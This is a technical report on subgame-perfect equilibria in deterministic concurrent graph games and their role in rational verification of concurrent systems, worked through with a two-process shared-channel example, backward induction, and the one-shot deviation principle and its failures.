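# Subgame-perfect equilibria in deterministic games and their use in verifying concurrent systems

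## Concurrent systems modelled as games

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, such that no player gains by switching to another strategy, at the start or after any sequence of allowed moves. The economist Reinhard Selten defined the concept in 1965. Computer scientists use it to study concurrent systems, in which several programs or devices run at the same time and affect one another. They represent such a system as a game on a finite graph, with one player for each component. They ask whether a given set of strategies is an equilibrium, whether the game has one at all, and whether every equilibrium has some property the designer needs. This work is part of formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a system meets its specification (a precise statement of what the system must do).

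### Several players instead of one opponent

The older way to verify a system that reacts to its surroundings is to model it as a two-player zero-sum game, where everything outside the system is a single opponent and one side's gain is the other's loss. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Léonard Brice's 2024–2025 doctoral thesis, gives the example of a hydroelectric dam. The controller decides when to release water, and the opponent decides when it rains and when the grid asks for power. If rain comes while the water is high, the dam floods, so the controller must never let the water get high. A strategy that beats an opponent trying to flood the dam is safe in any weather, even though rain has no aims. A hospital elevator can be modelled the same way, since it should reach every requested floor even while a child keeps pressing the button for floor 1.

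The assumption gives useless answers for a self-driving car. Brice observes that if every other driver conspired to kill the passenger, the best strategy would be to keep the car locked in a garage. Real drivers have their own destinations, and a model that includes those goals can justify taking the car out.

Other systems have no single component whose side the analyst should take. An electricity grid has an operator, many consumers and many producers. A company that owns a dam loses money if it gets too few chances to sell, but it should not be able to profit at a competitor's expense by starting its turbines unasked. A protocol for the grid is stable only if no participant has a reason to break it, and a model with one system and one enemy cannot express that condition.

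Modelling agents by their objectives can also be more practical. In *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) point out that a step-by-step model of how a human or a complex robot behaves is hard to write, while its high-level objectives may be easy to state. However, unlike a guarantee against every possible environment, a guarantee against rational agents holds only if the analyst has their goals right and they pursue them competently.

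### The deterministic concurrent game

The basic model in what follows is the deterministic concurrent game. In the definition that Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, use, it consists of:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of players;
- for each player at each state, a non-empty set of available actions;
- a transition function, which maps a state and a joint choice (one action per player) to the next state;
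- for each player, a preference over the infinite sequences of states that can result.

At each state, all players choose their actions simultaneously, the transition function determines the next state, and the process repeats forever. Although real machines eventually wear out, infinite runs are convenient for modelling systems with no natural bound on the number of steps. For example, a dam should meet every request for power, and nobody knows in advance how many requests will come.

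A game is turn-based if at every state at most one player has more than one action. Brice considers only turn-based games, and many algorithms for subgame-perfect equilibria apply only to them. Some systems are not turn-based. Bouyer and colleagues mention timed games, in which every player picks a delay and the player with the shortest delay determines the next move, so no one knows beforehand whose turn it is.

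The running example of this report is a small concurrent game in which two processes share a channel and each has one message to send. The game starts at state s, where each process chooses to send or wait.

| State | Process 1 | Process 2 | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | send | wait | x (only message 1 arrives) |
| s | wait | send | y (only message 2 arrives) |
| s | wait | wait | s |
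| s | send | send | c (collision) |
| c | resolve | no choice | b (both messages arrive) |
| c | jam | no choice | c |

Runs are infinite, so a game that reaches one of the final states x, y or b stays there forever. A process wins, with payoff 1, on the runs where its own message is delivered, and gets payoff 0 on the others. Process 1 therefore wins if the game reaches x or b, and process 2 wins if it reaches y or b.

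When players choose simultaneously, the transition function is a table with an entry for every state and every joint choice, so its size grows exponentially with the number of players. With k players and two actions each, the table has 2^k entries per state, which is 1,024 for ten players and over a million for twenty. Bouyer and colleagues show by counting that a better encoding can shrink some of these tables but not all. With n states and m joint choices at each, there are n^(n·m) different tables, so under any encoding some table needs at least n·m·log₂ n bits. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2025) instead restricts the games to "b-bounded" systems, which also allow random moves. In these systems, at most a fixed number b of players have a real choice at any one state. Different players may be active at different states,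 so the total number of players can still be large. Turn-based games are the case b = 1.

### Histories, strategies and machines

A history is a finite path through the game, and a play is an infinite one. In the running example, the play is s, s, c, b, b, b and so on when both processes wait, then both send, and then process 1 resolves the collision. Its histories include s; s, s; and s, s, c.

A strategy for a player is a rule that picks an available action after every history, including histories the player never expects to see. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player. Since neither the game nor the strategies involve chance, a profile determines exactly one play from any starting state. Bouyer and colleagues let strategies depend on the states visited so far but not on the actions that led there, because components in a distributed system often see only the effects of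 one another's actions.

Under this broad definition, most strategies cannot be written down, and no device with a fixed amount of memory could follow a rule such as sending at s exactly when the number of visits to s so far is prime. Algorithms need a finite description of a strategy, which is usually a strategy machine. This is a finite-state machine (a Mealy machine, or transducer) with a set of memory states, an initial memory state, a rule for updating the memory, and a rule for choosing the action. After each step of the game, the machine reads the new state, updates its memory and outputs an action. For example, two memory states are enough to wait on the first visit to s and send on every later one. A strategy that needs only one memory state is called stationary, because its action depends only on the current state of the game.

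Papers differ on what the machine reads. In Rajasekaran and Vardi's work, it reads the states of the game. In *On the complexity of rational verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022), it reads the actions of all players, which gives each player more information about the others.

When every player uses a strategy machine, the play eventually enters a cycle. If the game has n states and the machines have m₁, …, m_k memory states, there are at most n·m₁·…·m_k combinations of game state and memory. The play returns to an earlier combination within that many steps, then repeats the same sequence of states and moves forever. In the running example, with two memory states for each process, the bound is 20. A finite initial segment and a loop therefore describe the whole infinite play, and an algorithm can compute the payoffs from them.

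### Objectives

Four kinds of objective will come up repeatedly.

- Reachability: the play must visit some state in a target set at least once. Both processes in the running example have reachability objectives.
- Safety: the play must never visit a state in a given set. The dam that must never flood has a safety objective.
- Parity: every state carries a number, and the least number that the play visits infinitely often must be even. An example is a delivery robot that must serve a premium customer before ordinary ones, in the long run.
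- Mean-payoff: every move carries a reward, and the player's payoff is the long-run average of the rewards. An automated solar plant that makes hydrogen may stop at night or for cleaning, as long as its average output is high.

Parity objectives are the least intuitive of these. In Brice's version of the robot example, if parcels for a castle keep arriving forever, the robot must keep delivering to the castle forever. The same rule applies to parcels for an apartment block, but only if castle parcels stop arriving. The encoding assigns 0 to a castle delivery, 1 to the arrival of a castle parcel, 2 to an apartment delivery, 3 to the arrival of an apartment parcel, and 4 to everything else. If an odd number occurs infinitely often, a smaller even number must too. With only the numbers 0 and 1, the player must visit states numbered 0 infinitely often, which is called a Büchi objective. With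 only 1 and 2, the player must visit states numbered 1 only finitely often, which is called a co-Büchi objective.

Conventions vary here too. *Constrained Existence Problem for Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria with ω-Regular Boolean Objectives* (2018) requires the greatest number, rather than the least, to be even. The difference is harmless, because subtracting every number from a large enough even number turns one convention into the other.

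The mean-payoff also needs a little care, since the average over the first n moves may keep oscillating as n grows. The usual definition takes the limit inferior, which is roughly the lowest level to which the averages keep coming back:

payoff = lim inf (n → ∞) of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n,

where rₖ is the reward for the k-th move. A plant that alternates between rewards 0 and 2 gets payoff 1, and it still gets 1 if a thousand idle days come first. Parity objectives ignore any finite beginning in the same way. Reachability and safety do not, since a single visit can settle them for good.

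Many papers state goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for describing infinite runs. LTL extends propositional logic with the operators "next" and "until", which can define "eventually" and "always". "Always, if there is a collision, then eventually both messages arrive" is an LTL specification for the running example.

### Nash equilibrium

Write μᵢ(σ) for the payoff of player i in the play that the profile σ produces, and (σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) for the profile in which player i switches to σ′ᵢ while everyone else keeps to σ. The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

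μᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ) ≤ μᵢ(σ).

When players can only win or lose, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no losing player could win by changing only their own strategy. This condition must hold from the start of the game, whereas in a subgame-perfect equilibrium it must hold after every history.

A game can have several Nash equilibria of very different quality. Bouyer and colleagues describe two wireless devices that trade bandwidth against energy. At each step, each device either raises its transmission power or leaves it unchanged. In one family of equilibria both devices settle at power level 1, and in another both settle at level 2. Some games have both equilibria in which every player loses and equilibria in which some or all players win.

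A game can also have no equilibrium. Suppose two players each pick heads or tails once, at the same time. One wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they pick, the loser would have won by picking the other side. John Nash's theorem that finite one-shot games always have an equilibrium relies on letting players randomise, which the strategies here do not allow.

### Three decision problems

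The checking problem is to decide whether a given strategy profile in a game, normally represented by strategy machines, is an equilibrium. Brice and colleagues study a more general version in which the machine may leave some choices open and so describe a set of profiles. The problem is then to decide whether all of them are equilibria. This version suits a protocol whose description leaves some choices to the programmers who implement it.

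The constrained existence problem is to decide, given a game with a lower bound xᵢ and an upper bound yᵢ for each player i, whether some equilibrium σ satisfies xᵢ ≤ μᵢ(σ) ≤ yᵢ for every i. With infinite bounds, the problem is whether an equilibrium exists. A game can have both good and bad equilibria, so we may learn little about the system from knowing only that one exists. In a game where each player either wins or loses, setting both of a player's bounds to 1 restricts the search to equilibria in which that player wins.

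Rational verification means checking whether a specification holds when the agents behave rationally. In one form, the specification must hold in every equilibrium of the game. In the other, which Brice and colleagues use, a player called Leader represents the system and has a fixed strategy, and the specification must hold against every rational response of the other players. The first form is close to the complement of constrained existence, because every equilibrium gives player i a payoff above t exactly when no equilibrium gives player i a payoff of at most t.

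Different papers use the word "verification" for different problems, which can mislead readers who compare their results. Rajasekaran and Vardi use "verification problem" for what this report calls the checking problem, and "realizability" for existence. *Rational Verification*, by Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, defines rational verification as establishing that a temporal formula holds in some or all equilibrium runs. The key problem for Gutierrez and colleagues is E-Nash, which asks whether at least one Nash equilibrium satisfies a formula, and so is related to constrained existence. They report that E-Nash is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, while Rajasekaran and Vardi place their verification problem for subgame-perfect equilibria in PSPACE. The two results concern different questions, games and goals.

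### Complexity classes

Such results place a problem in one of a few standard classes, based on how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the size of the input.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
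- coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such a certificate.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^p(n), where n is the size of the input and p is a polynomial.
- 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, 2^(2^p(n)).

A problem is hard for a complexity class if every problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Both terms describe worst-case difficulty. Brice notes that exponential-time algorithms are often used in practice, sometimes even where a polynomial-time algorithm exists but is cumbersome to implement or slow on small inputs.

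The size of the input matters as much as the complexity class. An input that includes a full table of joint choices is already exponential in the number of players, and Rajasekaran and Vardi warn that a PSPACE bound may then mean, in practice, doubly exponential time in that number.

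## What subgame perfection requires after a deviation

The Nash condition concerns only payoffs from the start of the game, so it puts almost no limit on what players plan to do in situations that never arise. Suppose that in the running example process 1 always sends at s and would jam forever after a collision, while process 2 always waits at s. The play is s, x, x and so on, so message 1 arrives and message 2 never does. Process 1 gets 1, the highest possible payoff. Process 2 gets 0, and if it sends instead, the game moves to c, where process 1 jams and process 2 still gets 0. Neither process gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

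This equilibrium depends entirely on process 1's plan to jam. But if a collision did happen, process 1 would get 0 by jamming and 1 by resolving, so it would have no reason to carry out the plan. Game theorists call this a non-credible threat. Process 1 doesn't have to announce the threat, which is just the part of its strategy for c. The play never reaches c, so watching the system run would not reveal the threat either.

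### The definition

Thomas Schelling had already described "incredible threats", but according to Kamiński the idea was hard to formalise. Selten solved this in his 1965 paper on competition among a few firms by applying the Nash condition again after every history.

Let h be a history that ends at state v. The subgame after h is the game that starts at v, where the payoff of a play is the payoff of the whole sequence, including h. Each player's remaining strategy responds to a further history h′ exactly as the original strategy responds to h followed by h′. A profile σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) if, for every history h, the remaining strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the subgame after h. Write μᵢ(σ | h) for player i's payoff when h happens first and everyone follows σ from then on. The condition is that, for every history h, every player i and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

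μᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σ′ᵢ | h) ≤ μᵢ(σ | h).

*The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) states the definition for turn-based games. The definition carries over to concurrent games because every subgame starts at the beginning of a round, when all players have seen the same states and none has yet chosen an action for that round.

"Every history" means every finite path that the rules allow, whether or not the profile prescribes it. In the equilibrium above, the history s, c occurs only if process 2 deviates, and s, s occurs only if process 1 does. The history s, y occurs only if both deviate in the same step. The definition covers all three, along with longer histories such as three rounds of waiting, a collision and five rounds of jamming.

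Including h in the payoff matters for reachability and safety objectives, because a visit during h may already have satisfied the former or violated the latter. For parity and mean-payoff objectives it makes no difference, so two histories that end in the same state lead to identical subgames. The players may still play differently after those two histories.

Every SPE is a Nash equilibrium, since the whole game is the subgame after the history that contains only the initial state. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) shows that a Nash equilibrium is optimal at every point of the play it produces. If a player could gain by switching strategy partway through that play, the player could have planned the switch from the beginning, so the profile would not be a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection therefore adds requirements only at histories that the profile does not produce.

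Selten originally called these equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he called that name premature and replaced it with "subgame perfect", because he had found that the 1965 definition left some problems in unreached parts of a game. These problems arise when players do not know exactly what has happened, since some decisions then do not begin a subgame and so are not tested. His new, stricter notion of a perfect equilibrium assumes that players make mistakes with small probabilities.

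### The two profiles in the running example

A profile is not an SPE if a player can gain by deviating from it after even one history. The first profile is not an SPE because, after the history s, c, it gives process 1 a payoff of 0, while resolving would give it 1.

Now suppose that both processes send whenever the game is at s, and that process 1 resolves whenever the game is at c. After any history that ends in s, the play continues to c and then b. After any history that ends in c, it continues to b. Both processes get 1 in either case, and no deviation can improve on that. After a history that ends in x, y or b, no choice makes a difference. The profile is therefore an SPE.

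In fact, both messages arrive in every SPE of this game:

- After any history that ends in c, process 1 can get 1 by resolving. In an SPE it must therefore resolve sooner or later, so a collision always leads to payoff 1 for both processes.
- At s, if the other process is never going to send, a process can get 1 by sending alone.
- If the other process is going to send at some point, a process can wait until then and send in the same step. This causes a collision, which also leads to payoff 1.

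Each process can thus secure a payoff of 1, and only plays that reach b give 1 to both. If the specification requires both messages to arrive, some Nash equilibria violate it, but no SPE does.

Brice's thesis has a simpler example. Adélaïde and then Barthélémy can sign a document, and both earn money if both sign. If neither plans to sign, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. However, it requires Barthélémy to refuse even after Adélaïde has signed, when signing would earn him money. Only the profile in which both sign is an SPE. According to Hillas and Kohlberg's *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Selten's key insight was that two irrational expectations can each make the other look rational. When neither plans to sign, Adélaïde sees no point in signing because she expects a refusal, and Barthélémy sees no loss in planning to refuse because he expects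 her not to sign.

In the channel game's bad equilibrium, process 1 gets its message through and only process 2 loses, whereas both signatories lose money in theirs.

Subgame perfection rules out only threats that would leave the punisher worse off if carried out. Suppose a collision destroyed message 1 for good, so that process 1 got 0 at c whatever it did. Jamming would then be as good as resolving, and the first profile would be an SPE. Osborne gives a similar example in which a firm threatens to fight any competitor that enters its market. The equilibrium that keeps competitors out is subgame perfect if the firm earns the same from fighting as from sharing the market, but not if it earns less. Ties like this are common when players can only win or lose, because a player who can no longer win gets the same payoff whether or not it punishes others.

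### Backward induction on a finite tree

When a game is certain to end and players move one at a time, backward induction finds an SPE by working back from the last moves. The tree below has the payoffs of one of Osborne's examples, with new names for the moves. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| Turn | Player | Move | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | stop | game ends with (2, 0) |
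| First | 1 | continue | player 2 moves |
| Second | 2 | accept | game ends with (3, 1) |
| Second | 2 | challenge | player 1 moves again |
| Third | 1 | settle | game ends with (1, 2) |
| Third | 1 | retaliate | game ends with (0, 0) |

On the third turn, player 1 prefers settling (payoff 1) to retaliating (payoff 0). Player 2 therefore prefers challenging (2) to accepting (1) on the second turn, so player 1 prefers stopping (2) to continuing (1) on the first. In the resulting profile, player 1 stops on the first turn and would settle on the third, and player 2 would challenge on the second. The payoffs are (2, 0).

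Backward induction always produces an SPE. Suppose instead that some player could gain by deviating in some subgame, and take a smallest such subgame. Nobody can gain by deviating in the subgames inside it, so after the first move the deviating player does at least as well by returning to the original plan. The player could therefore gain by changing only the first move. But backward induction chose that move because it was the best one given what follows, so no such gain is possible.

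Backward induction finds at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) in every finite tree in which players move one at a time. If several moves are equally good, it has to follow each one separately. One of Osborne's trees has six SPEs because of such ties, even though it has only two turns. Infinite games may have no SPE.

The tree also has a Nash equilibrium that relies on a non-credible threat. In it, player 1 continues and plans to retaliate if player 2 challenges, so player 2 accepts. Both players prefer the resulting payoffs of (3, 1) to the SPE payoffs of (2, 0). Subgame perfection is a condition on incentives and does not guarantee a good outcome.

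Backward induction does not apply directly to the channel game, because the processes can wait or jam forever, leaving no last move to start from. They also choose simultaneously at s, so the best action for one can depend on what the other does in the same round.

### Rational play after an irrational move

Player 2's challenge in the tree relies on predicting that player 1 will settle. But player 2 moves only if player 1 has continued, which a rational player 1 would not do under backward induction, so it is not obvious that player 2 should still trust player 1's rationality. Rabinowicz states the standard objection that backward induction requires players to expect rational behaviour at every point of the game, and to keep expecting it "come what may", even at points that only irrational play could reach.

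The best-known illustration is the centipede game, from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. At the last move, player 2 gets 11 by stopping and 10 by continuing. One move earlier, player 1 gets 8 by stopping but only 7 by continuing if player 2 then stops, so player 1 should stop. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so player 1 stops at the first one. If both players always continued, each would get 10.

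Rosenthal thought players should instead treat one another's future moves as uncertain. In one example, a player picks the better of two moves with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in payoff. Player 2 then stops at the last move with probability 0.9. At the move before, continuing is worth 7.3 to player 1 on average and stopping is worth 8, so player 1 continues with probability 0.22. The probability of continuing keeps rising as we work backwards and reaches 1 before we get to the first move, so a little doubt about the last moves of a long game can reverse the prediction for the first.

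Selten himself had found a similar problem in 1978. In his chain-store game, a company has branches in 20 towns and faces a potential competitor in each town in turn. The company gets 5 if a competitor stays out, 2 if it accommodates one that enters, and 0 if it fights. By backward induction, every competitor enters and the company never fights, for a total of 40. Most people would expect the company to fight the first few entrants to deter the rest, since it would get 100 if every competitor stayed out. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) reports that Selten took this as a sign that a theory of perfect rationality may be of little use for understanding how people act. Others blamed the model and showed that deterrence can be rational if there is even a tiny probability that the company prefers to fight.

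Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987, arguing that rational players would not necessarily keep to it after someone had deviated. Backward induction assumes common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Philip Reny objected, in van Damme's summary, that this assumption can no longer hold once a player has made an irrational move.

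Robert Aumann defended backward induction. His *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that if rationality is common knowledge in a game where players move one at a time and see every move, play follows the backward-induction path. *On the Centipede Game* (1998) shows that a weaker assumption is enough in that game. Player 1 stops immediately if it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the points actually reached.

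Part of the dispute is about what "if this point were reached" means. Aumann's 1995 theorem uses a notion of rationality that covers every point of the game, including those that play never reaches. Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality in this sense does not imply backward induction, and Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that both results are correct under different readings of "if this point were reached". *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) shows that, in a version of Aumann's framework, the minimal assumption for backward induction is that each player knows the players will be rational at later points, whatever they did at earlier ones, which the critics reject.

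Hillas and Kohlberg consider the reply that nothing after an irrational move matters, because rational players never reach that point. They find this convincing when the move is bad whatever happens next. It is less convincing in games like the tree above, where we can tell that continuing is a mistake only by working out what would follow. They also report that simply dropping the assumption leaves very little beyond the Nash condition.

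I think the objection is serious when SPE is used to predict what intelligent opponents will do in a long game. It is much weaker in the channel game.

At c, process 2 has deviated and process 1 has to act, so there is no evidence against process 1's rationality. Its choice is also easy, because resolving gives it 1 whatever process 2 does later.

Osborne interprets SPE in terms of players' experience rather than their reasoning about one another's rationality. Players occasionally make mistakes or experiment, so with long experience each learns how the others behave after every history. In an SPE, nobody who has learned this wants to change strategy. Selten's 1975 model similarly assumes occasional mistakes, but also requires mistakes at different points to be independent, so a player who has slipped once is no more likely to slip again. Random transmission errors may be independent in this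 way, but software bugs often are not, because a faulty program tends to repeat the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur. A deviation caused by a bug may therefore be good evidence that more will follow.

### Threats built into a program

Another objection is that programs' threats can be credible because programs, unlike people, can be made to carry them out. If process 1's code always jams after a collision and nobody can change the code, then process 1 will jam even though resolving would serve its objective better.

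Osborne points out that the standard model assumes players cannot commit themselves in advance, and that the analysis changes if they can. In one of his exercises, an army holds an island and has a bridge to retreat across. Both armies regard a fight as the worst outcome. With the bridge in place, the defenders would retreat from an attack, so the enemy attacks. If the defenders burn the bridge first, they would have to fight, so the enemy stays away. The defenders gain by giving up the option to retreat, and we model this as a different game in which they don't have that option.

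Commitment would also help in the tree above. If player 1 could bind itself to retaliate, player 2 would get 0 by challenging and 1 by accepting, so it would accept. The payoffs would then be (3, 1) instead of (2, 0).

In the channel game, committing to jam is a poor idea. Suppose we delete the action "resolve", so that a collision is permanent. The game then has an SPE in which only message 1 arrives, another in which only message 2 arrives, and a third in which both processes send and neither message arrives. In the third, a process that waited instead would let the other's message through but still get 0.

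Process 1 could go further and commit to its whole strategy, sending at s and jamming at c, which would give it the role of Leader in rational verification. Process 2 would then get 0 whether it sends or waits, so both responses are rational, and if it sends, process 1 loses its own message too. Committing to send at s and resolve at c works better, because process 2 then gets 1 by sending and 0 by waiting, so it sends and both messages arrive.

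Whether a program counts as a committed leader depends on who can change it and when. If process 1's operator can install a new version after a collision, the model should include that update as a move. An operator who wants message 1 delivered would replace the jamming code, so the threat would again be non-credible.

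## When it is enough to test one changed move

Showing directly from the definition that a profile is an SPE requires comparing each player's strategy with every alternative after every history. Even small games have many alternatives. Suppose two players each pick one of two actions in each of three rounds, and the state records all earlier choices. Each player then has to plan for 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, so each has 2^21 strategies, or over two million.

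The one-shot deviation principle cuts this to 21 tests per player. In a one-shot deviation, a player changes their next action and then returns to the original plan. According to the principle, a profile is an SPE exactly when no player gains from a one-shot deviation after any history. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, credits the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the theory of optimal sequences of decisions. Dynamic programming applies here because, if we hold the other players' strategies fixed, the remaining player faces a one-person decision problem. The principle therefore works for simultaneous moves as well as for turn-based games.

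### The proof when the game is certain to end

An SPE passes every test because no deviation from it is profitable, including a one-shot deviation. For the converse, suppose a profile passes every test but some player has a profitable deviation after a history h. Choose a profitable deviation that departs from the plan the fewest times along the play it produces, and consider its last departure, after a longer history h′.

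From h′ onwards, the player changes one action and then follows the plan. This is a one-shot deviation in the subgame after h′, so the player would do at least as well by following the plan at h′ too. Undoing this last departure therefore leaves a profitable deviation with one fewer departure, which contradicts the choice of a profitable deviation with the fewest departures.

The tests have to include histories that the plan never produces. Suppose a single player can quit immediately for a payoff of 1 or go on to a second decision, where quitting gives 0 and going on gives 2. The plan is to quit both times. At the start, changing only the first decision lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, and changing only the second leaves it at 1, so the player gains only by changing both. The plan never reaches the second decision, but testing there exposes the mistake, because changing that one action raises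 the payoff from 0 to 2.

### Continuity at infinity

In an infinite game, a player may deviate from a strategy infinitely often, so there may be no last deviation to undo. The usual remedy is to assume that the game is continuous at infinity, which means that moves far in the future have little effect on payoffs. Formally, for every ε > 0, there is a number n such that any two plays with the same first n moves give each player payoffs that differ by less than ε.

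Discounted rewards have this property. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the payoff is

(1 − δ)(r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …), with δ = 0.9.

Two plays that agree on the first n moves then differ in payoff by at most 0.9ⁿ, which is below 0.01 from n = 44 onwards.

Ray proves the principle under this condition by shortening the deviation. Suppose a deviation gains at least 2ε. The player can follow it until the remaining moves affect the payoff by less than ε, and then return to the plan. This shortened deviation still gains more than ε, and it departs from the plan only finitely many times, so the proof for finite games applies to it.

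The condition comes from Fudenberg and Levine's *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, published in 1983 and reprinted in 2008. They cut off an infinite game after a finite number of rounds and looked at profiles from which no player can gain more than ε in any subgame. As the number of rounds grows and ε shrinks, the limits of these profiles are the SPEs of the infinite game. He and Sun (2020) also credit them with proving that SPEs exist in infinite games with finitely many actions under this condition.

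### The plan "always leave"

Without such a condition, the principle can fail even with one player and a single repeated decision. Suppose a player at state a can either stay there or move to state d and never return. The player gets a payoff of 1 for staying at a forever and 0 for leaving at any time.

The plan "always leave" tells the player to leave whenever the game is at a. A player who stays once, or any finite number of times, before returning to the plan still gets 0. But staying forever gives 1, so the plan is not even a Nash equilibrium.

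This is a safety objective, since the player wins by never visiting d. The same problem arises for the dam in the first section. A controller that plans to flood the valley at the next step, whatever has happened so far, passes every one-shot test.

The failure does not depend on ties between payoffs. *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2015) describes a game in which player 1 moves on odd turns and player 2 on even turns, and each can stop the game or continue. If the game stops on turn w, both players get −1/w when w is odd and 1/w when w is even. If it never stops, both get 1. Suppose player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops. The game then stops on turn 2, and both get 1/2.

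Player 1 would lose by stopping. If player 2 continues once on turn w and stops at the next opportunity, player 2's payoff falls from 1/w to 1/(w + 2). Each further delay lowers the payoff again, but continuing forever gives 1. The one-shot tests here therefore make continuing seem like a mistake for player 2.

*Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) proves a one-deviation principle without assuming continuity, for profiles that end the game from every point. "Always leave" is such a profile. The result does not contradict these examples, because the paper's definition of an SPE only compares the available moves at each point, taking the rest of the profile as given. That definition accepts "always leave", which Selten's definition rejects.

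### Why reachability goals escape the problem

Reachability goals are not continuous at infinity either, but the one-shot principle still holds for them. In the channel game, both processes get 0 if they wait at s forever. If process 1 instead sends after a thousand rounds of waiting, it gets 1, even though the first thousand rounds are the same.

Suppose a losing player has a deviation that wins. The resulting play reaches the player's target after finitely many moves, and later moves cannot undo the win. The player can therefore return to the original plan once the play reaches the target. This new deviation still wins and departs from the plan only finitely many times, so by the proof for finite games, some one-shot deviation also gains.

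For the channel game's good profile, the principle leaves only three deviations to test: process 1 waiting once at s, process 2 waiting once at s, and process 1 jamming once at c. None of them helps, since both processes already get 1. These three tests cover infinitely many histories because each process's action depends only on the current state. The checking algorithms for strategy machines extend this idea to machines with memory.

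Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger identify a general condition, lower semicontinuity, that covers both discounting and reachability. If a sequence of plays follows a given play for longer and longer before departing from it, and their payoffs approach some value, the given play's payoff must not exceed that value. Payoffs may therefore drop in the limit but not jump up. Under this condition, if an infinite deviation raises a player's payoff, following it for long enough before returning to the plan does too. "Always leave" violates the condition because every play that eventually leaves has payoff 0 and the play that never leaves has payoff 1.

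In *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game*, Streufert (2023) proves a related result for games in which players do not always see one another's moves. He divides the game into pieces, each running from the start of one subgame to the start of the next. In a deterministic concurrent game, each piece is a single round.

For the objectives in this report, the position is as follows.

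| Payoff | Are one-shot tests always enough? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted rewards | Yes | Distant rewards hardly matter |
| Reachability | Yes | A winning deviation succeeds after finitely many moves |
| Reaching a target as quickly as possible | Yes | A faster route is also finite |
| Safety | No | The player may have to avoid a state forever |
| Parity | No | The player may have to visit a state infinitely often |
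| Mean-payoff | No | Finitely many rewards do not change the average |

### Weak and very weak equilibria

*Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria and their Application to Quantitative Reachability* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2015) turned these restricted tests into equilibrium concepts. A weak SPE requires that, after every history, no player gains by a deviation that changes only finitely many choices. A very weak SPE requires this only for one-shot deviations.

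A strategy profile is a weak SPE if no player can gain in any subgame by a deviation with finitely many departures. This is equivalent to no player gaining in any subgame by changing a single move, even in games where the one-shot principle fails. A deviation with finitely many departures always has a last one, so the proof for finite games works without any assumption about payoffs. The one-shot principle is therefore the claim that every weak SPE is an SPE.

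We can relax the Nash condition in the same two ways, by testing finite or one-shot deviations from the start of the game only. The resulting concepts, weak and very weak Nash equilibrium, differ. In the earlier example with two decisions, quitting both times is a very weak Nash equilibrium because no single change helps at the start, but it is not a weak one because changing both decisions does help. The proof of equivalence fails here because it relies on testing the last departure in its own subgame, which the Nash variants do not cover.

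Neither weak SPE nor Nash equilibrium implies the other. "Always leave" is a weak SPE but not a Nash equilibrium. In the channel game, the profile in which process 1 threatens to jam is a Nash equilibrium but not a weak SPE, because a single change at c shows that the threat is not credible.

### Weak SPEs in games without an SPE

Researchers turned to weak SPEs mainly because they exist in many games that have no SPE. Brihaye and colleagues give a small example. Two players take turns, starting with player 1, and each can end the game or pass. With payoffs in place of their costs, the outcomes are:

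| Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 ends the game | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 ends the game | 2 | 1 |
| Both pass forever | 0 | 2 |

This game has no SPE, but it has a weak SPE in which player 1 always passes and player 2 always ends the game. Player 1 gets 2 and would get only 1 by ending the game. Player 2 gets 1, and still gets 1 after passing any finite number of times. Player 2 could get 2 by passing forever, but that deviation does not count against a weak SPE.

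Bruyère, Le Roux and colleagues (2016), in *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria*, proved that every turn-based game on a finite graph has a weak SPE if its payoffs are prefix-independent, meaning that they do not depend on any finite beginning of the play. Parity and mean-payoff objectives have this property. The researchers also proved that a weak SPE exists in every turn-based game with only finitely many possible outcomes, which covers win-or-lose reachability and safety.

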